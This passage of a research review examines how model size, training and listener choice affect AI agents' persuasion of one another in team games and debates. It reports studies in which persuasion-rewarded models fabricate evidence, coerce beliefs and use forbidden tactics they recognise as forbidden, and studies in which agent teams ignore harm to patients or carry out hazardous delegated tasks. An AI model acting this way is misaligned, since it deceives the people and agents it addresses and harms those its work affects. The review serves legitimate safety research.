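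If Δ is the resulting share of votes that the persuader changes, the researchers could fit

Δ = a + b × log₁₀(N) + c × T + d × T × log₁₀(N).

Here N is the model's size relative to the smallest one in the experiment, and T is 1 for copies with the seed agent's training and 0 for the others. The smallest untrained model achieves a, and an untrained model gains b from being ten times larger. Training adds c for the smallest model, and d is how much that benefit changes with each tenfold increase in size.

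If the skill must be trained, c should be large and b close to zero. If larger models persuade better, b should be clearly positive. If both are positive, the two positions are compatible, and the remaining question is how much size and training each contribute. A negative d would mean that larger models gain less from the training, perhaps because they already argue well. This would fit Gemini's result.

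The researchers should also run the untrained copies with a vanilla prompt, and this time let them choose their own votes. If more capable models make worse teammates because of their disposition, the larger copies should move the team towards defection under the vanilla prompt and towards cooperation when given the instruction.

The five games per condition that Hsing and colleagues used to test larger teams would be far too few to detect a modest difference in persuasion between models. Suppose one model gets 30% of teammates to switch and another gets 35%. Researchers would need about 1,400 votes per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Four teammates voting in ten rounds provide 40 votes per game, so this would take about 35 games per model if the votes are independent. Votes in the same game probably aren't independent, and a correlation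 of only 0.1 between them would raise the requirement almost fivefold, to roughly 170 games.

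## Can training replace size, and at what cost?

Like the seed agent, other small models have become more persuasive through training. Researchers have trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to argue with other models, and some did better than much larger ones. In several of these studies, the researchers rewarded the model directly for changing a listener's mind, which Hsing and colleagues did not do.

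### Rewarding a model for changing minds

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) takes its definition of persuasion from economics. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, a sender chooses what information to reveal, and a receiver updates its beliefs and acts on them. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 30% chance that a policy works, and will adopt it only if the chance is at least 50%. A sender that always reveals the truth gets the policy adopted 30% of the time. It can do better by committing in advance to a test that every good policy passes and that three in seven bad ones also pass, even if the committee knows how the test works. A policy then passes 30% + 70% × 3/7 = 60% of the time. Half of the policies that pass are good, which is just enough for the committee to adopt them, so it adopts twice as often.

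The persuader's gain is the improvement in its expected payoff:

gain = v(μ) − v(μ₀),

where μ₀ is the receiver's belief before the message, μ is its belief afterwards, and v is the payoff the sender can expect when the receiver holds that belief. In the experiments, the payoff is the receiver's position on a claim, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), so the gain is the number of points the receiver moves. The senders write ordinary arguments and don't commit to anything beforehand, so the results tell us more about persuasion in general than about the theory.

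Cheng and You tested seven senders on 475 claims from collections of human debates, with Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver. After three rounds of argument, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, moved the receiver by 1.27 points on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04 and GPT-4o by 0.62. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters moved it by between 0.23 and 0.42. A single message from any sender had little effect, and even DeepSeek-R1 moved the receiver by only 0.23 points with one.

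Cheng and You conclude that persuasive ability improves with size, but their Llama results don't fit this well. Llama-3.3-70B gained 0.44 points, hardly more than the 0.42 that Llama-3.1-8B gained with about a ninth of the parameters. The large gains came from DeepSeek-R1, Claude and GPT-4o, which differ from the small models in training as well as size.

Cheng and You then trained Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning, with the gain as its reward. After about 2,700 training examples, its gain over three rounds had risen from 0.21 to 0.38. That nearly matches the untrained 70-billion-parameter model but closes only 16% of the gap with DeepSeek-R1. The small model also improved against receivers it had not trained with. Against Mistral-7B, which is easier to persuade, its gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67, compared with 1.81 for DeepSeek-R1. Cheng and You consider small models significantly weaker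 persuaders than the leading ones, even after training.

### Anticipating objections

Small models often repeat their opening argument instead of responding to the listener. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models to anticipate the listener's likely objections. Of all the studies, this one comes closest to training the habit of answering teammates' objections, which Hsing and colleagues attribute to their seed agent.

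In each conversation, the persuader argues for a controversial claim that the listener initially opposes, and each side speaks three times. To prepare, the persuader lists reasons why someone might reject the claim. For example, two objections to the claim that the United States doesn't need a vice president are that the vice president breaks ties in the Senate and that they support the president's executive and diplomatic work.

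A separate, much smaller program then estimates how strongly the listener agrees with each objection at that point in the conversation. Han and colleagues trained it on about 25,000 examples for which they had asked a listener directly. The persuader's prompt includes three objections and their estimates. In one sample, the estimates are 8 out of 8 for the objections about executive and diplomatic work and 4 out of 8 for the one about the tie-breaking vote in the Senate, so the persuader would probably do better to attack the last one.

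The persuader plans in private and writes a short argument, and the listener replies. Han and colleagues then ask the listener how far it agrees with the claim and how far it agrees with the opposite claim, each on a scale from 0 to 4. If the answers are a and b, its agreement is

S = 0.5 + (a − b)/8.

A listener that agrees with everything scores 0.5, so the persuader gains nothing from mere agreeableness. When agreement rises, the reward is the share of the remaining distance that the persuader has covered:

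reward = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before).

The persuader's main reward is the share of the remaining gap to full agreement that it closes. Moving the listener's agreement from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore earns 0.5, as does moving it from 0.75 to 0.875. When agreement falls, the penalty is the share of the previous agreement that was lost. Smaller terms in the reward discourage repetition and excessive length.

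Han and colleagues compared this method with plain reinforcement learning, which leaves out the objections and estimates, and with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful conversations. The table shows the average percentage-point rise in agreement across three listeners.

| Persuader | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Plain reinforcement learning | ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.8 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
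| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.4 | 12.7 | 21.8 | 24.4 |

Among larger models without this training, Gemma-3-27B scored 17.3, DeepSeek-R1 17.0, GPT-4o 12.5 and Llama-3.1-70B 10.6. The trained Llama persuader beat Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 by about seven points. Han and colleagues call their models' advantage over these two marginal, which is true only of the Qwen persuader. Size alone again predicted scores poorly, since the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

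The Qwen persuader's success depended heavily on the listener. Both persuaders trained against Qwen2.5-7B, and training raised the Qwen persuader's score against that listener from 8.4 to 19.2. Against Phi-4, which was not used in training, its score rose by only half a point, and Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 scored eight or nine points higher. The Llama persuader's training transferred much better to Phi-4, raising its score from 19 to 30, about level with Gemma's and DeepSeek-R1's.

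The information about objections helped little without training. When Han and colleagues added it to the untrained Qwen model's prompt, the model's score against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4 to 8.2. The larger models gained at most a point and a half. This supports Hsing and colleagues' view that a prompt doesn't teach a model how to deliberate, although giving a model a list of objections is not the same as instructing it to answer them.

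A persuader trained with the list of objections but without the estimates scored 11.9 against Qwen2.5-7B, below the 14.7 from plain reinforcement learning. It apparently also needed information about which objections this particular listener held. With that information, the persuader made more concessions, looked for common ground more often and answered more objections before the listener raised them. In conversations of ten turns per side, its score kept rising after the score from plain reinforcement learning had levelled off, and it finished 10.6 points ahead.

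A small model can therefore become more persuasive than a larger one without the same training. Neither study trained a large model this way, though, so a large model might benefit just as much.

### Training small and large models alike

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models of different sizes in the same way, but they taught them when to be persuaded, a skill related to persuading others. A good teammate accepts a correction when mistaken and holds firm when right.

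To create the training data, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each answered a trivia question independently and then discussed it. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies. It might appeal to logic, emotion or its own credibility, or it might respond in an accepting or a resistant way. Each reply led to further replies, so a discussion grew into a tree. A reply's score was

score = 1 if its answer is correct (otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies directly below it.

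A reply could therefore score well by leading to the right answer later in the discussion. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired alternative replies from the same point in a discussion and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one. They included as many pairs in which the higher-scoring reply accepted the other side's argument as pairs in which it resisted. They call this persuasion-balanced training.

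Llama-3.1-70B improved only when it was trained both to accept good arguments and to resist bad ones. On a test split evenly between the two, it scored 58% before training and 75% after. Training it only to resist lowered its score to 32%, because it then rejected corrections as well, and training it only to accept lowered its score to 54%.

Balanced training improved Llama-3.1-8B from 43% to 61% on the same test, slightly above the untrained large model's score. The large model gained almost as much from the same training, so its advantage barely changed, from 15 points to 14. Training and size both helped, and neither replaced the other. The large model also improved when trained on discussions between much smaller models, so developers may not need a larger teacher model to train it.

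The training had a clear effect on mixed teams. When an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B discussed trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the team's accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the larger model spoke first than if the smaller one did. Both models initially answered independently, and then the first speaker read the other's answer and reconsidered its own. When the larger model went first, the smaller one often persuaded it to abandon a correct answer.

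Persuasion-balanced training of the larger model raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74% and made the order of speaking matter much less. Before training, speaking order lowered the team's accuracy by 82% of the initial accuracy gap between the two models, compared with 18% afterwards. On common-sense reasoning questions, which weren't in the training data, the difference between the two orders fell from 5.3 points to 0.8.

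A larger model can therefore lose an argument it should win because it gives in too easily. This might partly explain why Kimi K2 did worse than the seed agent among four unmodified teammates. However, trivia questions have correct answers, and a model can compare how plausible two answers are. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether their trained 8-billion-parameter model would change its answer, almost entirely from the probabilities it gave the two answers. In a social dilemma, a model may have no such guide to which side is right.

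### Why copying examples worked for the seed agent

Supervised fine-tuning on arguments by Kimi K2 was enough to make the seed agent influential, but Hackenburg and colleagues gained almost nothing from fine-tuning models on conversations that had persuaded people. Han and colleagues also had little success with fine-tuning, and their listeners were models, so the difference isn't simply that people are harder to influence this way.

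The most likely explanation is that the seed agent mainly learned what to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues and Han and colleagues told their models which side to take, and the models already argued for it, so fine-tuning could only help by improving their arguments. An unmodified Qwen3-14B often argues for defecting. Imitation can teach it to argue for cooperating instead, which will raise the team's cooperation rate even if its arguments become no more skilful.

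The source of the examples probably mattered too. Han and colleagues trained their models on the models' own successful conversations, which contained little that the models couldn't already do. The seed agent copied a much larger model, which had detailed instructions to respond to earlier speakers.

Training a model on comparisons between two replies at the same point in a conversation may work better than training it to copy only successful conversations. Some conversations succeed because the listener is easily persuaded, but the two replies in a comparison share the same listener and question.

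Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) give some support to this idea in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B to join a group's discussion as it solved a puzzle. The trained agent looks for points on which members hold conflicting beliefs and prompts them to reconsider, without supplying answers. In one puzzle, the group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, but people often choose 4.

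Nath and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce training data. It played both the agent and the group, wrote several possible interventions at each turn, and scored each by how much it helped the group. The researchers kept the best and worst interventions as a pair. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in six ways and placed each version in groups of GPT-4o-mini agents.

Groups found the correct cards 35.5% of the time when the agent had only learned to imitate the better interventions. They succeeded 48.5% of the time with the best method, which taught the agent to prefer the better intervention to the worse one, both with and without a description of the group's disagreement. The model was the same size in both cases, so the improvement came from the training method. Comparisons alone don't guarantee an improvement, since one established method for learning from pairs did no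 better than imitation, at 35.2%.

It is also unclear how much the interventions contributed to the groups' success. Nath and colleagues ran another version in which group members acknowledged each suggestion but were told not to act on it in their next move. Four of the six agents did better in this version, and the best method rose to 52.6%. The researchers say this method is robust to being ignored because later interventions can make up for earlier ones. But it is hard to give the suggestions much of the credit if groups do better when told not to act on them.

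These results suggest that imitation was a good way to give the seed agent a cooperative disposition, and that comparisons or direct rewards might add persuasive skill. With direct rewards, however, a model may also learn to use dishonest arguments if they work.

### What else the reward teaches

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief. The models acted as prosecutors in 1,221 criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether a model had invented any.

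The prosecutor, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, argued its case over three turns to a juror played by a larger Qwen model, which couldn't see the list of evidence. The juror's belief that the defendant was guilty started at 50%, or at 10% in the "stubborn" version. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

Before training, the smaller prosecutor model raised the stubborn juror's belief by 49 percentage points and the larger one by 37. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, both raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. Training therefore removed the difference between the two sizes, although any remaining difference would have been hard to see this close to the maximum.

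With the stubborn juror, the models also went from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six, even though their instructions told them to be honest. The number of different misaligned tactics they used per case rose by more than 25%. These included distorting real evidence and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to believe instead of giving reasons. By the end of training, the models used false information in 73% of cases with the neutral juror and in nearly all cases with the stubborn one.

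Without further training, the models also invented more claims when they had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet.

Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 trials to find which tactics were associated with larger changes in belief, after controlling for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest associations, but so did some legitimate tactics, such as appeals to logic. The reward didn't depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training gave the models no incentive to use honest ones over dishonest ones.

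This differs from Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive to people. One reason may be that the juror could not check the prosecutor's claims and had no outside knowledge of the case. In the Red-Black Game, every agent can see the payoffs, so a seed agent trained to change votes would find it harder to lie about the payoffs. It could still misdescribe the rival's intentions or make promises on the rival's behalf.

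Some of the fabrication was unintentional. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, the models often answered yes, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. As training went on, the fabrications became more obvious, but the models became worse at recognising them.

### Reducing the fabrications

To reduce misconduct, Wei and colleagues gave the models a list of 31 permitted and 11 forbidden tactics, with definitions. In some versions, they also fine-tuned the models on 614 honest trials from either the model itself or GPT-5.4-mini. These measures reduced misconduct at first, by 45% for Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on GPT-5.4-mini's trials. Most of the benefit disappeared once the researchers again rewarded the models only for changing beliefs. Some models correctly identified the forbidden tactics in their private reasoning, then used them anyway.

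A seed agent learns its good behaviour by imitating carefully chosen examples. Later reinforcement learning could undo that behaviour if it uses the wrong reward.

Another remedy was to train the models to recognise fabricated evidence. They became almost perfect at it, but their use of misaligned tactics hardly changed. If false claims earn a reward, training can still encourage a model to make them even when it can identify them as false.

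Penalties worked better. For each forbidden tactic that a judging model detected, Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward:

reward = change in belief + format bonus − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics.

The stubborn juror's belief could change by at most 0.9, so the penalty for three forbidden tactics was enough to cancel out a perfect result. Together with the list of tactics, the penalty cut misconduct by 57% for Qwen3-4B and 55% for Qwen3-8B. It reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion, which includes false information.

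The best trade-off between persuasion and honesty came from combining the list, the honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini and the penalty. Misconduct fell by 72% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one, while the change in the juror's belief grew by 31% and 49%, respectively. Training on belief alone increased it by about 76% and 132%, so making the models more honest removed more than half of that gain. Even so, Wei and colleagues found that the two small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

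The penalty is only as reliable as the model that detects the tactics. In these experiments, the same Qwen model played the juror and judged the prosecutor's conduct, so a prosecutor could have earned a higher reward by learning to use tactics that model didn't detect. Developers could check for this by having people or a different model review some of the trials.

Wei and colleagues have not shown whether larger models would fabricate less under the same pressure. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, larger open models made more accurate claims than smaller ones with the same post-training, but none of these models had been rewarded for changing anyone's mind.

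## Does the advantage of size depend on the listener?

When Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen persuader, its score more than doubled against one listener but rose by only half a point against another. A persuasion score therefore depends on the listener as well as the persuader. A study with a single listener, such as the one by Cheng and You, might have ranked persuaders differently with another listener, and might also have found a different effect of size.

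### Measuring influence in both directions

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether comments were sarcastic and whether statements were positive or negative, and answered yes-or-no questions that need common sense. Two models first answered separately, each with a short explanation. If they disagreed, one (the listener) saw both answers and explanations and answered again.

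The researchers ran each step ten times to see how far the listener's probabilities shifted. Suppose a listener calls a comment sarcastic in two of ten tries. After reading another model's case for sarcasm, it does so in nine, a shift of 0.7. Where possible, the researchers also tested the opposite direction and added the two shifts. This listener could move at most 0.8 towards "sarcastic" and 0.2 towards "literal", so the total can't exceed 1. An influence score of 0 means the persuader had no effect, and 1 means the listener always adopted the persuader's answer.

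Sometimes an argument backfires and makes the listener surer of its original answer. Laustsen and colleagues score this separately. Otherwise, a persuader that won over half its listeners and made the rest surer of their original answers could appear to have had no effect.

Llama-70B and Qwen-72B are almost the same size, but they influenced each other very unequally. On sarcasm, Qwen's influence on Llama was 0.53, while Llama's on Qwen was 0.13. When Llama's arguments backfired, they did so strongly, by 0.58 on average.

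Across the largest model of each family, scores varied more with the listener than with the persuader. The standard deviation was 0.19 for how easily models were influenced and 0.10 for how much they influenced others. Gemma-27B was the easiest to influence on all three tasks, even though it answered the sarcasm items consistently on its own, giving the same answer in all ten tries for about 98% of them.

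### Where the larger models' lead comes from

To study size, Laustsen and colleagues paired a large and a small model from the same family. The larger models were more persuasive on average, mostly because they were good at persuading copies of themselves. In mixed pairs, the larger model's lead disappeared for Gemma and Llama but not for Qwen. The table shows influence scores averaged over the three tasks, calculated from the researchers' detailed results.

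| Family | Larger model persuading smaller | Smaller model persuading larger |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (27B and 4B) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama (70B and 8B) | 0.40 | about 0.44 |
| Qwen (72B and 7B) | 0.53 | 0.23 |

Laustsen and colleagues conclude that small models can persuade as well as larger ones, but the two columns differ in the listener as well as the persuader. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma tried to persuade the 27-billion-parameter one, which is very easy to influence, and this may have made up for weaker arguments.

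The comparison is fairer if both persuaders face the same listener. One persuader is then a copy of the listener, and copies can disagree only on items where the model gave both answers during its ten tries. The next table therefore uses only items on which each model gave both answers.

| Listener | Influence of the larger model | Influence of the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-27B | 0.90 | 0.82 |
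| Gemma-4B | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The larger model did better in all four cases, including the two in which the smaller model was arguing with a copy of itself. Llama shows no such pattern. With Llama-8B as the listener, the smaller model scored 0.35 and the larger one 0.31. These comparisons are rough, because the mixed Gemma and Qwen pairs each had fewer than twenty suitable common-sense questions. Still, they suggest that size gave Gemma and Qwen a modest advantage, though Gemma's did not appear when only the mixed pairs were compared.

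The choice of listener mattered more than model size. On the same kind of items, Gemma-27B's influence ranged from 0.51 with GPT-OSS-20B to 0.90 with copies of itself. That difference of 0.39 is more than twice the largest gain from size in the table.

Smaller models' arguments also backfired more strongly than larger models' did, especially in the Gemma and Qwen families. Laustsen and colleagues suggest that listeners may treat a poor justification as evidence for their own view.

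### What the explanations do

An agent can become more persuasive when explanations are hidden. Laustsen and colleagues hid both models' explanations on the sarcasm task, leaving only their answers. Llama-70B's influence on Qwen-72B rose from 0.13 to 0.53. Qwen's influence on Llama fell from 0.53 to 0.45, so its explanations had apparently helped a little.

Llama's explanations may have made Qwen less likely to agree, but Qwen also could no longer see its own reasons. When the researchers instead hid Qwen's whole earlier answer and left Llama's explanation in place, Llama's influence rose further, to 0.76. Seeing its own earlier answer seems to have kept Qwen from changing it.

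This could matter in the Red-Black Game, where agents speak one after another. A teammate that has already posted its reasons for defecting may be harder to persuade than one that hasn't spoken yet. If so, part of the seed agent's success could depend on how early it speaks.

Another test paired Llama-70B with GPT-OSS-20B, the most persuasive model on sarcasm. The researchers swapped the two models' answers, so that each saw the other's answer and explanation as its own earlier opinion. Both models gave more weight to GPT-OSS's explanations, whether those were presented as their own or as the other model's. GPT-OSS's explanations averaged 23 words, while Llama's averaged 7 and often just restated its answer. The larger model may have been less persuasive simply because it hardly argued, which a different prompt could probably fix.

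These experiments allowed only one exchange, and the questions had correct answers. A team in a social dilemma has several speakers and a conflict of interest, so the scores may not apply there, but the warning about comparing persuaders tested on different listeners still does.

### Leading models and their listeners

Newer commercial models' success at persuasion also depends heavily on the listener. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had six models try to persuade three listeners. In two of the settings, a data privacy review and a code review, the listener checked a proposal against written rules that gave it grounds to refuse. Each side could send up to four messages.

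The researchers compared the probability of approval in runs with and without a prompt telling the persuader to influence the listener. In the privacy review, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the persuader, the prompt raised that probability by 37.5 percentage points when the listener was Gemma 4-31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters. The probability barely changed (−0.8 points) when the listener was Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model.

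In a third setting, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The persuader scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or no meeting. The scheduling figures below are changes in this score, so they aren't comparable with those in the other two columns.

| Persuader | Listener | Privacy review | Code review | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
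| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemma 4-31B | +0.38 | +0.64 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | +0.64 | −0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini | +0.20 | +0.26 | +0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemma 4-31B | +0.16 | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | +0.23 | −0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | +0.46 | +0.39 | +0.25 |

Whether Opus or GPT-5.4 is the better persuader depends on the listener. In the privacy review, Opus moved Gemma more than twice as far as GPT-5.4 did, while GPT-5.4 moved GPT-5.4 Mini more than twice as far as Opus did. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either comparison. A study with only one of these listeners would have found a clear winner.

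How far a listener can be persuaded also depends on the task. Sonnet looks impossible to persuade in the privacy review, but in the code review Opus moved Sonnet as far as it moved Gemma. In scheduling, Sonnet often offered a compromise, and persuaders that had been told to push for their preferred slot turned it down. Many of these negotiations ended without a meeting, which explains the negative scores, and the persuaders would have done better by pushing less.

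The effects probably overstate persuasive skill somewhat. A model prompted to persuade could keep arguing after a rejection, but the comparison runs ended at the listener's first decision. The figures also exclude runs where the researchers detected false claims, so the two sets of runs may differ in other ways. Neither problem easily explains why the ranking of the persuaders reverses when the listener changes.

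Smith and colleagues found no clear overall ranking of the six persuaders. Most of the models' sizes aren't public, so the study can't estimate the effect of size. But it shows how a larger model could beat a smaller one with one listener and lose to it with another.

### The seed agent among other models

Hsing and colleagues put their Qwen seed agent on teams with two other kinds of unmodified teammates: Llama-3.1-8B, which is smaller than the seed agent, and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which is larger. They ran five games in each of the three test scenarios.

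With one seed, the average cooperation rate rose from 65% to 92% among Llama teammates and from 41% to 66% among Mistral teammates. The gains are nearly equal, at 27 and 24 percentage points, but the Mistral teams had more room to improve. The seed closed 77% of the gap to full cooperation among Llama teammates and 41% among Mistral teammates, which supports Hsing and colleagues' description of Mistral as harder to influence.

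The results for Mistral were also much less consistent. Cooperation rose by 43 points in the bare version of the game, 20 in the trade scenario and 10 in the graphics-processor scenario. For Llama, the gains were 28, 30 and 22 points.

As before, some of each gain comes from the seed agent's own vote. The table includes an estimate, from the earlier voting model, of the rate with a silent agent that always votes to cooperate.

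| Unmodified teammates | No seed | Expected with a silent cooperator | Measured with one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 80% | 92% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 41% | 61% | 66% |

The seed's vote could explain 20 of the 24 points gained among Mistral teammates. Each Mistral teammate's probability of voting to cooperate would have to rise by only about 3 points, from 45% to 48%, to produce the measured rates, compared with about 12 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen.

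The Mistral average combines scenarios with very different results. In the bare version, the team cooperated about 22 points more often than the model predicts for a silent cooperator. In the trade scenario it matched the prediction, and in the graphics-processor scenario it was about 10 points below it. With five games per scenario, chance could account for much of the difference. The evidence that one seed persuades Mistral teammates is weak, and most of it comes from the bare version.

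Adding seeds brought the Mistral teams to 72% with two and 95% with three, though three seeds can outvote their teammates.

Mistral is larger than the seed agent, but its size may not be why it resisted. Gemma-27B is similar in size to Mistral and was the easiest listener to influence in the experiments by Laustsen and colleagues. Comparing two kinds of teammates from different developers can't separate the effect of the listener's size from that of its training.

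### Does it help to persuade a relative?

The seed agent is a modified copy of its Qwen teammates. If this similarity makes its arguments more persuasive to them, some of its advantage over Kimi K2 would come from the similarity rather than from its training in persuasion.

The results for Llama teammates count against a large kinship effect. By the estimate above, the Qwen seed agent moved each Llama teammate about as far as it moved each Qwen teammate, so kinship is clearly not necessary for it to be persuasive. But Llama may be easier to persuade, which could hide a benefit of kinship in this comparison.

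Llama teams reached 97% cooperation with the seed trained from Llama-3.1-8B and 92% with the Qwen seed. Hsing and colleagues treat the two results as equivalent. Even so, the Llama seed did at least as well with a little over half the parameters, so being from the same model family as its teammates might have made up for its smaller size.

A Llama seed among Qwen teammates would complete the comparison. Let QL be how far a Qwen seed moves Llama teammates, and name the other three combinations in the same way. If each result is the sum of the seed's skill, the listener's openness to persuasion and a bonus k when the two are related, then

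(QQ + LL) − (QL + LQ) = 2k.

The difference (QQ + LL) − (QL + LQ) isolates the kinship bonus, because each seed and each kind of listener appears once on either side of the minus sign, so their separate effects cancel. In the voting model, the Qwen seed moves Qwen teammates by about 10 points (QQ) and Llama teammates by about 12 (QL), while a Llama seed moves Llama teammates by about 22 (LL). The bonus is therefore positive if a Llama seed would move Qwen teammates (LQ) by less than 20 points, which seems likely, since the Qwen seed moves them by only 10.

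That estimate is fragile because the rates for Llama are close to 100%, where small changes in cooperation imply large changes in how teammates vote. If the Llama seed's team had cooperated in 92% of rounds instead of 97%, LL would be about 14 points rather than 22, and the threshold for LQ would fall from 20 to 12.

Other models aren't consistently more receptive to models from their own family. In the experiments by Laustsen and colleagues, copies of Llama-70B had an influence of 0.54 on it, while three models from other families scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on comparable items. GPT-OSS-20B was far more receptive to its own copies when judging sarcasm, but not when judging whether statements were positive. On sarcasm, its copies scored 0.67 and the other models 0.21 or less. In the code review by Smith and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was the most effective of the six persuaders at persuading GPT-5.4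 Mini, but Sonnet moved a copy of itself by only 0.18, compared with 0.48 for Gemma.

### Choosing the listeners

A fair test of size would give every persuader the same set of listeners, including some from its own model family and some from others. If the larger persuader does better with most listeners, size probably helps in general. If the ranking of persuaders changes from listener to listener, an average would hide the main result, and researchers should report results for each pair of persuader and listener.

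Comparing persuaders also requires listeners that are swayed by some arguments but not others. Almost any argument sways Gemma-27B on sarcasm, so its responses barely distinguish a good persuader from a mediocre one. A listener that never changes its answer is no more useful. Training can also change how easily a listener is swayed, since Stengel-Eskin and colleagues taught models to resist bad arguments.

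Researchers should also record which way each listener moves. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, used a promising design for studying size, in which Qwen1.5 models with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters served as both persuaders and listeners. The study measures persuasion by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a listener's beliefs before and after an argument. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, this is

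½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. A listener that starts evenly divided and ends up 80% in favour gets exactly the same score as one that ends up 80% against. By this measure alone, a persuader whose arguments always backfired could look very effective.

A measure of persuasion in teams should exclude the persuader's own behaviour. Hsing and colleagues did this in a public goods game, which has no team vote, by counting only the unmodified agents' contributions. These averaged 58.5 with no seeds (modified agents), 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four. These contributions are better evidence of influence than the cooperation rate, although the unmodified agents may have been responding to the seeds' generosity as well as to their arguments.

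Future tests should include at least some listeners more capable than the persuader. The seed agent's teammates had between 8 and 24 billion parameters, and none was a leading model. A good next step would be to place the seed agent on a team of unmodified Kimi K2 or Gemini agents that had begun to defect. One team wouldn't be enough, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma had a lot of influence on its larger relative and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen had very little.

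## Are groups of bigger models safer?

How well a model persuades its teammates depends on its training, its instructions and its listeners as well as its size. This bears on an appealing argument about safety:

1. Larger models are individually better behaved.
2. Good behaviour includes bringing others along.
3. So a group behaves better when its members are larger models.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if a model behaves in a group much as it does alone and leads the others towards something good.

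The first premise is at best a loose generalisation. OpenAI's o3 answered fewer of its teammates' requests than the weaker o3-mini did, and Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did. Even if larger models do behave better individually, that doesn't establish that groups of them are safer.

### The same model alone and in a team

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave five Anthropic models the same jobs, once as a single agent and once as a team of nine copies. Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes, so the comparison is by capability.

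One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

No program can do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. If the program treats n patients, the average cost in dollars is

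500 + 35n.

The budget therefore allows 14 treatments, enough to catch at most half of the cases. Catching 95% takes at least 27 treatments, at an average cost of $1,445, so the agents had to either miss many cases or exceed the budget.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than single agents. The single agents must therefore have caught at least 59% on average, which is more than the budget allows, so they put patients ahead of the budget to some extent. The teams caught at most 41%, which means the programs they built missed at least 16 of the 28 patients with sepsis.

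The gap between a model alone and in a team was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. This doesn't show that capability makes teams less safe, because on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A small gap also doesn't necessarily mean that a team is safe, since a model that does equally badly alone and in a team has no gap. But nothing in these results suggests that the gap closes as models improve.

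In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who had no direct contact with one another. Agents in teams were less likely to check the finished program for harmful results. When they did find harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility and find that it accounts for much of the gap. An agent that sticks to its assigned part can contribute to the group's failure even though, as they point out, it is following instructions, which developers usually want.

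An agent's place in a hierarchy also affects safety. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of a set of hazardous tasks when it worked alone and 61.2% when a more permissive model delegated the same tasks to it.

### Refusing without persuading

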